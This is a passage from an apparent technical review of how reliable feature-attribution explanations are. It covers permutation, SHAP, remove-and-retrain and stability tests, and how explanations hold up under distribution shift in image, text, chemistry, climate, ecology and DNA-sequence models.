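Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained an image classifier to 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New models trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still held most of the information the task needed, so the first model's accuracy fell mainly because the inputs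 were unfamiliar.

Shuffling a feature between samples causes similar trouble. In permutation importance, a researcher shuffles the values of feature $j$ and records how much the model's total error rises:

$$\text{VI}_j = \sum_i \Big[L\big(y_i, F(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, F(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the error for one sample and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is sample $i$ with a shuffled value for feature $j$. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a data set records sex and pregnancy, shuffling creates pregnant men. (This is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker led the ImageNet study.)

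Hooker and Mentch tested how shuffling affects feature rankings, using simulated data in which ten features had known weights. The first five features all had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. In a smaller simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data from the same source. The networks' predictions differed much more away from the training data, where shuffling puts many of the test points.

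SHAP can have the same problem. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression with interaction terms on Boston house prices. For one house with a value of 8.8, the model predicted 6.0. To explain that prediction, SHAP ran the model on invented houses, including one with a predicted price of −1000, and gave the property tax rate a score of 448. Shuffling the features affected a random forest trained on the same data much less, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

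Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the usual account of what goes wrong when researchers replace some of a model's input features. They argue that, for a single trained model, the replacement clearly caused any change in the prediction. They object instead that the model never learned in training how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights. Readers, however, expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data.

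For example, suppose $x_5$ was 1 for every patient used to train the five-feature model. Training could then leave an extra term $w(x_5 - 1)$ in the model with any weight $w$, because the term is always zero on the training data. If the random starting weights lead to $w = 4$, deleting $x_5$ lowers the prediction by 4. A ranking that puts $x_5$ second then has a deletion area of 0.08, better than the 0.22 for the ranking that puts it last. Another training run might give $w = 0$, in which case the ranking that puts $x_5$ last would score better.

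The extra term is not always an artefact, though. If $x_5$ really is 0 for patients at a new hospital, the term lowers their real predictions, and a faithful explanation has to include it.

Deletion scores are hard to compare across a distribution shift. Deleting features from a familiar input makes it less like the training data, but a shifted input already differs from that data before anything is deleted. Deletion may therefore add different errors to the two scores, so subtracting one from the other won't necessarily cancel them.

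### Remedies and their costs

Sara Hooker and her team propose a test called remove-and-retrain. The researcher deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the explanation is good, accuracy should drop sharply. By this test, input gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, although both had seemed to work in the test without retraining.

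Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five levels of deletion, with five training runs for each combination, so they trained 450 models per data set. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five levels and three runs, and reports that even this took too much computation for ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) likewise gives results only for CIFAR10, a collection of small images.

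Remove-and-retrain also says little about the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this criticism, arguing that the test is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the data set. An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows the difference, although they use it to argue for retraining. They generated data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

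The task was to predict whether the signal $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ were nonzero, so only four of the 16 features carried the signal, while the disturbance $\eta$ affected all of them. When the team deleted the 12 signal-free features first, the original linear model quickly got worse, but retrained models did not get worse until the team began deleting the signal features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a good score to the worst possible ranking, which put the signal-free features first.

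But a linear model has good reason to use the signal-free features, because they reveal $\eta$, which the model can then subtract from the other features. The best weights are roughly proportional to $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d})/\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2$, which is generally nonzero for the signal-free features. Retraining showed, correctly, that a model can do without those features, but faithfulness concerns the original model, which did use them.

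A researcher studying shift can retrain the models on altered data from the old hospitals, then test them on altered data from the new one. If the models also trained on data from the new hospital, there would be no shift left to test.

Hase and colleagues instead prepare the model for word deletion during its original training by adding a copy of each training text with most of its words hidden at random. Across six data sets, this lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 points.

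The preparation also changed the verdicts on explanation methods. One of the scores Hase and colleagues use is sufficiency, the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only the words an explanation selects:

$$\text{Suff} = F(x)_{\hat y} - F(\text{Replace}(x,e))_{\hat y}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $e$ marks the selected words, and Replace hides the rest. A lower score means a more faithful explanation. On a data set of sentence pairs, LIME scored 20.0 with an ordinary model and another method, Anchors, scored 11.9, so Anchors looked more faithful. With the prepared model, LIME looked more faithful, scoring 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0.

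Unlike remove-and-retrain, this remedy works for individual predictions, but it can't help a scientist explain a model that somebody else has already trained. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that it removes all influence of the starting weights.

In permutation tests, researchers can shuffle a feature in a way that preserves its relation to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues first transform each feature to follow a normal distribution. They then predict the feature being tested from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. In the Boston data, this cut the importance of one zoning variable in the linear regression from about 220 to 0.72. Their proof that the shuffled data have the right distribution assumes a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution. Gene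 expression data may not meet this assumption.

Hooker and Mentch compare this kind of restricted shuffling with retraining the model after dropping or shuffling a feature. These methods gave similar rankings in their simulation, but each requires either new models or a good description of how the features depend on each other.

These remedies can also hide what a model uses. In the invented cancer example, genes A and B always had equal expression, and the model used only B. Restricted shuffling leaves B unchanged, because A predicts it perfectly. Dropping B and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy either, because the new model uses A. Both remedies therefore give B an importance of zero, whereas ordinary shuffling would have shown that the original model depends on it.

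Researchers disagree about which answer counts as correct. Hooker and Mentch praise ordinary shuffling of features in linear models because it recovers the known weights however correlated the features are. Borgonovo and colleagues ran the same ten-feature simulation, but they define true importance so that it falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for each correlated feature, because each adds little that the other doesn't supply. By that standard, the result that Hooker and Mentch call accurate is an error. Hooker and Mentch's standard is better for learning what the model uses, while Borgonovo and colleagues' is better for deciding which measurements are worth collecting.

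### Which inputs should have similar explanations?

Many stability tests make a small change to an input and check whether the explanation stays the same. Kiourti and colleagues object that a change that looks small to a person may be large for the model. When they added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the classifier misclassified about half of the noisy copies. Raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85%. An explanation should probably change when the prediction does, so a low stability score on such copies may reflect the model's fragility rather than a flaw in the explanation method.

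They propose to count two inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are also similar. Let $F_y$ be the model's raw score for the predicted class and $g$ the explanation method. The inputs similar to $x$ are

$$\mathcal S = \{\tilde x : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\ \lVert\tilde x - x\rVert_2 \le \rho\}$$

and the instability of the explanation is the average of $\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert_2$ over that set.

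To find such inputs, Kiourti and colleagues trained a separate image generator for every image they tested, which took about 46 seconds for a small image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. An older stability measure ranked the explanation methods differently for well-trained models than for versions trained only briefly. On CIFAR10, for example, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the briefly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both.

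A consistent order is encouraging but doesn't prove that the order is right. The outputs may also be less similar than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large $\delta$, and their published training formula penalises output differences smaller than $\delta$ instead of larger ones. In practice, the main requirement seems to be that the predicted class stays the same.

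If a model is more fragile on new data, the same amount of noise will change more of its predictions there, and its explanations will score as less stable on an ordinary stability test even if the explanation method works properly. Comparing explanations only between inputs with matching outputs, in both familiar and shifted data, would reduce this problem. Kiourti and colleagues tested only images and did not compare familiar with shifted data, so nobody has shown how much difference this would make.

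### Stability belongs to the model and the method together

Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers shouldn't call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared explanations from an early and a late stage of training, using LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods that produce heatmaps from gradients. For each method, they marked the region of the image highlighted at each stage, then divided the area the two regions shared by the area they covered together. A score of 1 means the regions are identical.

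| Network | Region overlap, LayerCAM | Region overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Heatmap correlation, LayerCAM | Heatmap correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the highest under Grad-CAM++. Only these two models change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so the result is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. Their data support a broader claim than theirs, that a model's ranking depends on the score as well as on the explanation method. When they correlate the heatmaps instead of comparing regions, ResNet50V2 comes first under both methods.

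They recommend DenseNet201 because its overlap hardly changes between methods, and suggest that benchmarks report the variance of a model's stability across methods:

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j - \bar s)^2$$

where $s_j$ is the model's stability under the $j$-th of $m$ methods and $\bar s$ is its average. The variance is misleading alone. It is about 0.005 for both InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, although InceptionV3 has much higher overlap under either method. InceptionV3 even has a slightly higher average than DenseNet201, at 0.710 against 0.695.

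One objection is that explanation methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is normal and may be informative. Elangovan and Ting partly accept this, but reply that it further weakens a claim based on a single method. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't imply that the methods should agree, as the earlier example of integrated gradients and Shapley values showed.

A team testing for the effects of shift can avoid that dispute by comparing each method's results on shifted data with the same method's results on in-distribution data. If rank agreement falls from 0.70 to 0.55 under SHAP and from 0.60 to 0.46 under integrated gradients, both methods show a drop of about 0.15, although their levels differ. If it falls only under SHAP, the team should suspect something specific to SHAP, such as the choice of reference patients, before concluding that the model's explanations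 in general have become less stable.

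## Do feature attributions become less reliable on shifted data?

Feature attributions sometimes become less reliable on shifted data, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers score reliability. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of the same models on familiar and shifted data and reported large drops in reliability for wildlife photographs and maps of urban land. In a similar test on product and film reviews, faithfulness scores often rose on the shifted data.

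### Camera traps and urban land

The wildlife data set, Terra Incognita, has about 11,000 photographs from camera traps at four locations, sorted into ten classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on three locations and tested it on the fourth, holding out each location in turn. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, another method that makes heatmaps from gradients.

Their fidelity score is the area under an insertion curve, so higher is better. The curve shows the model's score for the correct class as the original pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the photograph, scaled so that the full photograph scores 1.

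The study compared three training methods. Standard training minimises the average error. GroupDRO minimises the error in the environment where it is highest, and IRM is designed to find features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment.

| Data and score | Training | Familiar data | Held-out environment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, fidelity | Standard | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.194 |
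| Camera traps, fidelity | GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 0.145 |
| Camera traps, fidelity | IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.092 |
| Urban land, scientific consistency | Standard | 0.535 | −0.113 | 0.648 |

Relative to its score on familiar photographs, fidelity on unfamiliar ones was 24.9% lower for standard training, 19.5% lower for GroupDRO and 15.0% lower for IRM. (Li and colleagues give 20.8% for GroupDRO, which doesn't match their own table.) IRM's smaller fall isn't much of an improvement, because its fidelity was so low to begin with. Its score on familiar photographs was barely above that of standard training on unfamiliar ones, and its score on unfamiliar photographs was the lowest of the three.

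Li and colleagues also conclude from example heatmaps that GroupDRO and IRM produce less robust explanations than standard training. Their averages don't support this for GroupDRO, which had a smaller fall than standard training and a slightly higher held-out score.

Some of the drop in fidelity may come from wrong predictions rather than worse explanations. At the held-out locations, the standard model classified only 46.1% of the photographs correctly. If it mistakes a coyote for a dog, restoring the pixels it relied on may barely raise the coyote score. Li and colleagues argue that explanations can be unreliable even when the prediction is correct, but they support this with examples and don't give separate averages for correctly classified photographs. However, fidelity was highest at a location where accuracy was 42.1% and lowest at one where accuracy was 49.8%, so it didn't simply follow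 accuracy. With only four locations, this is weak evidence either way.

Image content can also affect this kind of score. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that in satellite images, the same kind of land often appears in several parts of a scene. Removing a few pixels then hardly changes the prediction, as with the interchangeable binding sites in DNA. If one region has more scenes like this than another, explanations for that region could score lower even if they are equally good.

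The urban-land data divide the world's land into 997,022 grid cells. Each has nine attributes describing its terrain, population and past urban cover, and the model predicts what fraction of the cell was urban in 2010. The environments are nine world regions. Li and colleagues explained these predictions with input gradients and measured scientific consistency with the cosine similarity

$$\text{SC} = \frac{\phi\cdot r}{\lVert \phi\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

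where $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $r$ is a reference list. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. The reference comes from the explanations of models that domain experts had verified. This is therefore a test of scientific agreement, but only of agreement with other models' explanations.

Li and colleagues report this fall as 32.4%, apparently by dividing 0.648 by 2, the width of the score's range. They divided the falls in fidelity by the starting score, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. Dividing this fall by the starting score would give 121%, which is hard to interpret.

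The scores behind the −0.113 average also differed sharply between regions. Africa, East Asia and Oceania scored between 0.78 and 0.86, well above the average on familiar data. Europe scored 0.100. The other five regions scored between −0.50 and −0.86, meaning that their explanations pointed largely the opposite way from the reference.

A single dominant feature with the wrong sign can cause a near-reversal like that, even if the other attributions are correct. If the reference is $(3, 1)$, an explanation of $(-3, 1)$ scores −0.8, while one of $(3, -1)$, where only the smaller feature has the wrong sign, scores 0.8. Li and colleagues do not report whether a dominant feature had the wrong sign in their case.

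Russia had the lowest agreement of the nine regions and also the smallest prediction error. The error may be small only because much of Russia has almost no urban land to predict. A scientist who checked only the error would still have missed the low agreement between explanations.

The definition of the score doesn't specify whether all regions share the same reference. If they do, a correct explanation would score badly wherever urban growth has different causes.

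### Faithfulness scores can rise

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) expected explanations to be less faithful on shifted data, just as models are usually less accurate. They trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of reviews from one source, then explained its predictions on reviews from that source and from two others. They repeated this for each of six sources, which gave twelve shifts in total.

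They scored five attribution methods in two ways. Let $p(\hat y\mid x)$ be the model's confidence in its prediction for text $x$, let $R$ be the words an explanation ranks highest, and let $0$ be a blank input. Comprehensiveness is the loss of confidence from hiding the top words, as a share of the loss from blanking the whole text:

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid x_{\setminus R})\big)}{\max\big(0,\; p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid 0)\big)}$$

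Sufficiency is the share of that total loss that the model avoids when it sees only the top words. Higher is better for both scores, although Hase and colleagues used a version of sufficiency in which lower was better. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each score over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

The score for a random ranking of the words also changed under shift. The table shows sufficiency for a model trained on Yelp reviews. The attribution method is scaled attention, which multiplies the model's attention scores by their gradients and was the most faithful of the five methods.

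| Test reviews | Scaled attention | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The raw score rose under both shifts. On SST, the random ranking's score rose even more, so the advantage of scaled attention over chance more than halved. On IMDB, the advantage grew. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend judging an attribution method by how far it beats the random ranking.

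By that standard, their published scores show no general fall for scaled attention. Its advantage in sufficiency grew in six of the twelve shifts, shrank in five and stayed the same in one, and the counts for comprehensiveness are identical. Integrated gradients had little faithfulness to begin with by this measure, as their advantage in sufficiency was never more than 0.05, even on familiar reviews. That advantage shrank in seven of the twelve shifts, but most of those changes are only 0.01 or 0.02, in scores with two decimal places.

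These are reviews, not scientific data, but the camera-trap experiment also needs a random baseline, and Li and colleagues don't report one. Their result therefore shows that the score fell, but not how much of the fall comes from the explanations. Suppose restoring pixels in random order would have scored 0.50 at the familiar locations and 0.31 at the held-out ones. The heatmaps would then have beaten chance by 0.278 and 0.274, and almost none of the 0.194 fall would reflect worse heatmaps.

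Tests on molecules need a baseline as well. *MPGE* (2026) explains graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. One of its faithfulness checks is whether the selected part of a molecule preserves the model's prediction and confidence. An input with no bonds passed this check in 48.6% to 91.7% of cases, depending on the data set.

### Training a model to have consistent explanations

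Li and colleagues also propose a training method meant to keep explanations reliable under shift. It has five steps:

1. Take two training samples with the same outcome from different environments, $x_e$ and $x_{e'}$. These could be photographs of coyotes from two camera sites.
2. Blend them into $\tilde x = \tau x_e + (1-\tau)x_{e'}$, where $\tau$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. With the distribution they use for $\tau$, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one photograph.
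3. Explain both originals and blend the two explanations with the same $\tau$.
4. Explain the blended sample, and penalise any difference between its explanation and the blended explanation.
5. Penalise large attributions, so that explanations become sparse. Without this, an explanation that spreads the credit evenly over every feature would satisfy step 4.

If $g$ is the explanation method, $\ell$ the ordinary prediction error and $D$ a measure of the difference between two explanations, training minimises

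$$\ell(F(x_e), y) + \lambda\, D\big[g(\tilde x),\; \tau g(x_e) + (1-\tau)g(x_{e'})\big] + \gamma\big(\lVert g(x_e)\rVert_1 + \lVert g(x_{e'})\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two penalties. The method adds no parameters, but in one test it raised the training time from 18.4 to 33.1 minutes.

It improved the average scores on held-out environments in all three data sets. The third, VLCS, consists of about 25,000 photographs from four collections.

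| Held-out data | Measure | Standard training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | Fidelity | 0.584 | 0.644 |
| Camera traps | Accuracy | 46.1% | 53.0% |
| VLCS | Fidelity | 0.819 | 0.840 |
| VLCS | Accuracy | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Urban land | Scientific consistency | −0.113 | 0.471 |
| Urban land | Prediction error | 0.00097 | 0.00079 |

Li and colleagues scored the new method's explanations only on held-out data, so we don't know whether its scores fall less under shift or just start higher. The urban-land improvement is also less complete than the average suggests. In the five regions where explanations had pointed the opposite way from the reference, scores rose to between 0.06 and 0.32, which means the explanations were no longer reversed but still agreed only weakly with it.

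To see which parts of the method mattered, they removed one penalty at a time and tested on one of the VLCS collections. With the inconsistency of explanations under standard training set to 1, the full method reduced it to 0.773, the consistency penalty alone to 0.909, and the sparsity penalty alone to 0.364. Surprisingly, explanations were most consistent with the sparsity penalty alone, probably because it shrinks all the attributions and therefore the differences between them.

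Consistency across environments is a poor substitute for faithfulness. The sparsity penalty alone made explanations more consistent but lowered fidelity from 0.758 to 0.698 and accuracy from 74.6% to 71.2%. The full method reached a fidelity of 0.772, which is 0.014 higher than standard training, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.01. CGC, an older method that trains for consistent explanations, had the second-lowest inconsistency of the six methods on the camera-trap images but the lowest fidelity, at 0.298.

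Remedies for other kinds of explanation can have the same problem. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) adapts explanations built from learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, to shifted text. One of its two steps, used alone, reduced a faithfulness gap from 7.63 to 0 but also lowered a second quality score from 0.74 to 0.44.

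Li and colleagues suggest that their method improves predictions by making the model rely less on spurious features. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) supports the general idea that the right explanations can help a model generalise, because guiding the training of graph networks with known correct explanations improved their predictions on every shifted test set. But Li and colleagues' method isn't given the correct explanations. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so with input gradients it satisfies the consistency requirement perfectly even if it relies on a spurious feature. The sparsity penalty might then remove either the spurious feature or the real cause.

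Their stated goal, that a sample should have the same explanation in every environment, is also questionable. Suppose urban growth depends only on population, $x_1$, in region A and only on terrain, $x_2$, in region B. If $r$ is 0 in region A and 1 in region B, a correct model is $F = (1-r)x_1 + r x_2$. Its gradient with respect to $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ in region A and $(0, 1)$ in region B. If the two explanations had to be identical, at least one would be wrong.

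The actual penalty is more lenient. An equal blend of samples from the two regions has $r = 0.5$ and a gradient of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is exactly the blend of the two explanations. The gradient with respect to $r$, $x_2 - x_1$, also blends exactly, so the correct model incurs no consistency penalty. The method can therefore preserve real differences between regions, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee that explanations will be the same everywhere.

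A correct attribution can change when the data shift, even if the model stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two features. In the training data, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data these ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the first feature now contributes more than the second, so attributions that didn't change would be wrong.

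### Using an old explanation on new data

Two tests from 2020 preceded the work of Li and colleagues. In the first, *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) examined whether an explanation built on one population still describes the model on another. This matters to a scientist who has summarised a model at one hospital and wants to use the summary elsewhere.

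Lakkaraju and colleagues define an explanation as a simple model that imitates a complex one, and fidelity as the share of people for whom the two give the same answer. They used bail decisions from courts in two states, school records from two districts, and health records from two Californian counties. For each pair, they built the explanation on data from one place and tested it on data from the other. The table shows the results for a neural network. MUSE explains a model with if-then rules, and ROPE is their own method, here in a version that fits separate rules to several subgroups.

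| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

LIME and SHAP lost between 12% and 19% of their fidelity, and similar amounts with three other kinds of model. Both methods normally compute a fresh explanation for each prediction, but Lakkaraju and colleagues kept a few explanations from the first group and applied the nearest one to each new person. The losses show that old explanations transfer badly. They don't show how well either method explains a new person's prediction, and a fresh SHAP explanation might have done better.

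In their illustration, as in the earlier example of genes A and B, the explanation names the wrong one of two matching features. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives a more general theorem that a modest shift towards cases rare in training exposes errors a simplified explanation already had.

ROPE builds the explanation to survive the worst change within certain limits. If $B$ is the complex model and $E$ the simple one, it looks for

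$$\hat E = \arg\min_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ contains changes that are limited both in total and for each feature. For linear explanations, the algorithm approximates the change to each input that makes $E$ and $B$ disagree most, then adjusts $E$ to reduce the disagreement. In the example with two matching features, changing just one of them would reveal that the explanation names the wrong one.

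A small fall in fidelity can mislead when fidelity was low to begin with. A version of ROPE that uses a single logistic regression lost no fidelity on the school data, but it scored only 0.57 in both districts, which is close to what guessing might achieve on a yes-or-no prediction.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also varied the size of the shift in artificial data by changing the features' correlations, averages or variances. MUSE lost the most fidelity and ROPE the least. This is weaker evidence about scientific models because the training labels were random, so the network had no real pattern to learn.

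Another of their experiments comes closer to explaining a model from scratch on new data. They trained a logistic regression on one group in the bail data, then built explanations of it using the other group. The distance between the explanations' weights and the model's true weights was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for ROPE. They give no distances for explanations built using the original group, so we can't tell how much the shift contributed to these errors.

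The second test has the same limitation. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, present a method called PRoFILE, which trains a second network $G$ alongside the model to estimate the model's error. The importance of feature $j$ is the rise in the estimated error when that feature is hidden:

$$G(x_{\setminus j}) - G(x)$$

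PRoFILE was tested on artificial data with changed correlations or variances, and on photographs with added corruptions such as blur. The explanations were scored with a deletion test that measures the change in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the predicted probability $p$. PRoFILE scored higher than established methods on the artificial data and on every kind of corruption except glass blur, where the scores were similar. The paper shows only examples for a shift between two collections of handwritten digits.

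Thiagarajan and colleagues mostly compare methods on shifted data and do not report how far any method's score fell from its level on familiar data, so their results suggest which method to choose under shift, but not whether the shift made explanations worse. The estimated error may still be a useful warning, because it rose steadily as they made the corruptions more severe.

### Chemistry, materials, climate and ecology

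Chemists already have most of what they need for a direct test. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) trained graph networks to answer simple questions about 50,000 real molecules, such as whether a molecule contains a boron atom. The correct explanation is known in advance. If there is a boron atom, the explanation should highlight it, and otherwise no atom should stand out.

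The study's best network was nearly perfect on most tasks, but the explanations were often wrong even on familiar molecules. Integrated gradients ranked the relevant atoms above the others well, with an average score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when the pattern was absent, they correctly highlighted no atoms in only 39% of cases on average. PGMExplainer, a method designed for graphs, did so in 98% of cases, but its ranking score was only 0.76. Counting only correct predictions changed almost all scores by 0.06 or less, so the network's mistakes don't explain these failures.

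Proszewska and colleagues then applied the network to molecules from another database and to chemically invalid random combinations of atoms. The network still detected halogens, boron, phosphorus and a ring structure called indole with 98% to 100% success. They checked only the predictions on these shifted sets. Scoring the explanations as well would be an unusually clean test, because the predictions stay accurate and the correct explanations are still known.

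A trained network might still use something other than the intended pattern. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand, so that each detects a known chemical pattern. If an explanation of one of these networks is wrong, the explanation method is at fault. They also built a network that detects its pattern reliably but causes integrated gradients to spread the credit across the whole molecule.

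In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) created data with known rules for how molecules bind to proteins, and found that trained models could perform well without learning the correct rule. Many of the fragments that the attributions wrongly highlighted were correlated with others in the background data. Both problems arose without a shift, so wrong attributions for a new family of molecules may not be caused by the shift.

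In materials science, researchers have used attributions to study distribution shift without measuring how reliable the attributions are. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) trains a model on materials that lack a certain element, then trains a second model to predict the first one's errors across the whole data set. The second model's SHAP values indicate whether errors on materials containing the excluded element relate more to composition or to structure. This design partly avoids having to explain predictions on unfamiliar data, because the second model has seen the excluded element in training. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) holds out periodic table groups and crystal systems, but it compares prediction errors across these splits, not the quality of its SHAP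 values.

Climate researchers find it harder to establish what a correct explanation is. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour like that of the weather. Because the equations are known, researchers can calculate exactly how sensitive the system is to each variable and compare the attributions with those sensitivities. The paper notes that such complete checks are impossible for large Earth system models, where climate change also makes the data drift.

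*Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) compares machine-learning estimates of how climate change affected the risk of 380 days of extreme wildfire. "Attribution" here means attributing an event to climate change, not scoring features. For some days, the models disagreed about whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. This disagreement comes from their predictions for warmer or cooler climates, so it would remain even if every explanation of the models were faithful.

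The review *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) found explanation methods in 27 (19.7%) of the studies it covered. It recommends using explanations to answer specific questions, including whether a model behaves differently across environments.

Ecologists often want explanations that hold in more than one place, but they may compute them only on the data used to build the model. *Digging deeper* (2025) computes SHAP values for the environmental drivers of earthworm communities on the calibration data. *MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability* (2025) maps how much climate, human influence and other groups of variables contribute to predictions of where plants can grow. It warns that correlated variables may give climate a large contribution in a region where climate isn't the main reason the species does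 well. The map can therefore differ between regions because the ecology differs or because the correlations do. To tell which, ecologists would need to know the real drivers in both regions, or to simulate species whose drivers they had chosen.

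## Do explanations of DNA-sequence models hold for unfamiliar sequences?

Explanations of DNA-sequence models are often unreliable even on familiar DNA. Tests on individual people's genomes show that a model can also identify a genetic variant that affects a gene but get the direction of the effect wrong. Most of these tests have no comparable score for familiar DNA, so they can't measure how much reliability falls on unfamiliar sequences.

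### How attributions become biological claims

A sequence-to-function model takes a stretch of DNA and predicts something laboratories can measure in cells, such as whether a certain protein binds there or how strongly a gene is expressed. Enformer, for example, takes in 196,608 letters of DNA and predicts 5,313 measurements for human cells.

Biologists use these models' attributions to find binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes up or down. Each transcription factor prefers a short DNA pattern called a motif. If a run of neighbouring letters scores high and resembles a known motif, a researcher may conclude that the matching protein binds there. The program TF-MoDISco finds recurring patterns across many sequences by grouping similar high-scoring stretches.

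Biologists also use attributions to find causal variants. A variant is a position where people's DNA differs. Suppose replacing an A with a G at such a position raises a gene's predicted expression from 2.0 to 2.3. The in silico mutagenesis score is then +0.3, and a researcher may conclude that people with the G express the gene more. To support this conclusion, the attribution must identify the right position and have the right sign.

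A mutagenesis score is faithful to the model almost by definition, because it is the change in the model's output when one DNA letter changes. If changing a letter to G raises the predicted expression of a gene, the score agrees with the science only if people with the G really express the gene more.

### Explanations of familiar DNA

Even on familiar DNA, some explanation methods get the direction of a motif's effect wrong. In *TPCAV*, Yang and Mahony (2026) trained networks to predict where various transcription factors bind, then examined them with TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept chosen by the researcher raises or lowers a prediction. To define a motif as a concept, they inserted it into random stretches of the genome and fitted a linear classifier to detect it from the network's internal activity. For one cell line, TCAV wrongly indicated that the motif of the protein CTCF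 lowers, rather than raises, predicted CTCF binding.

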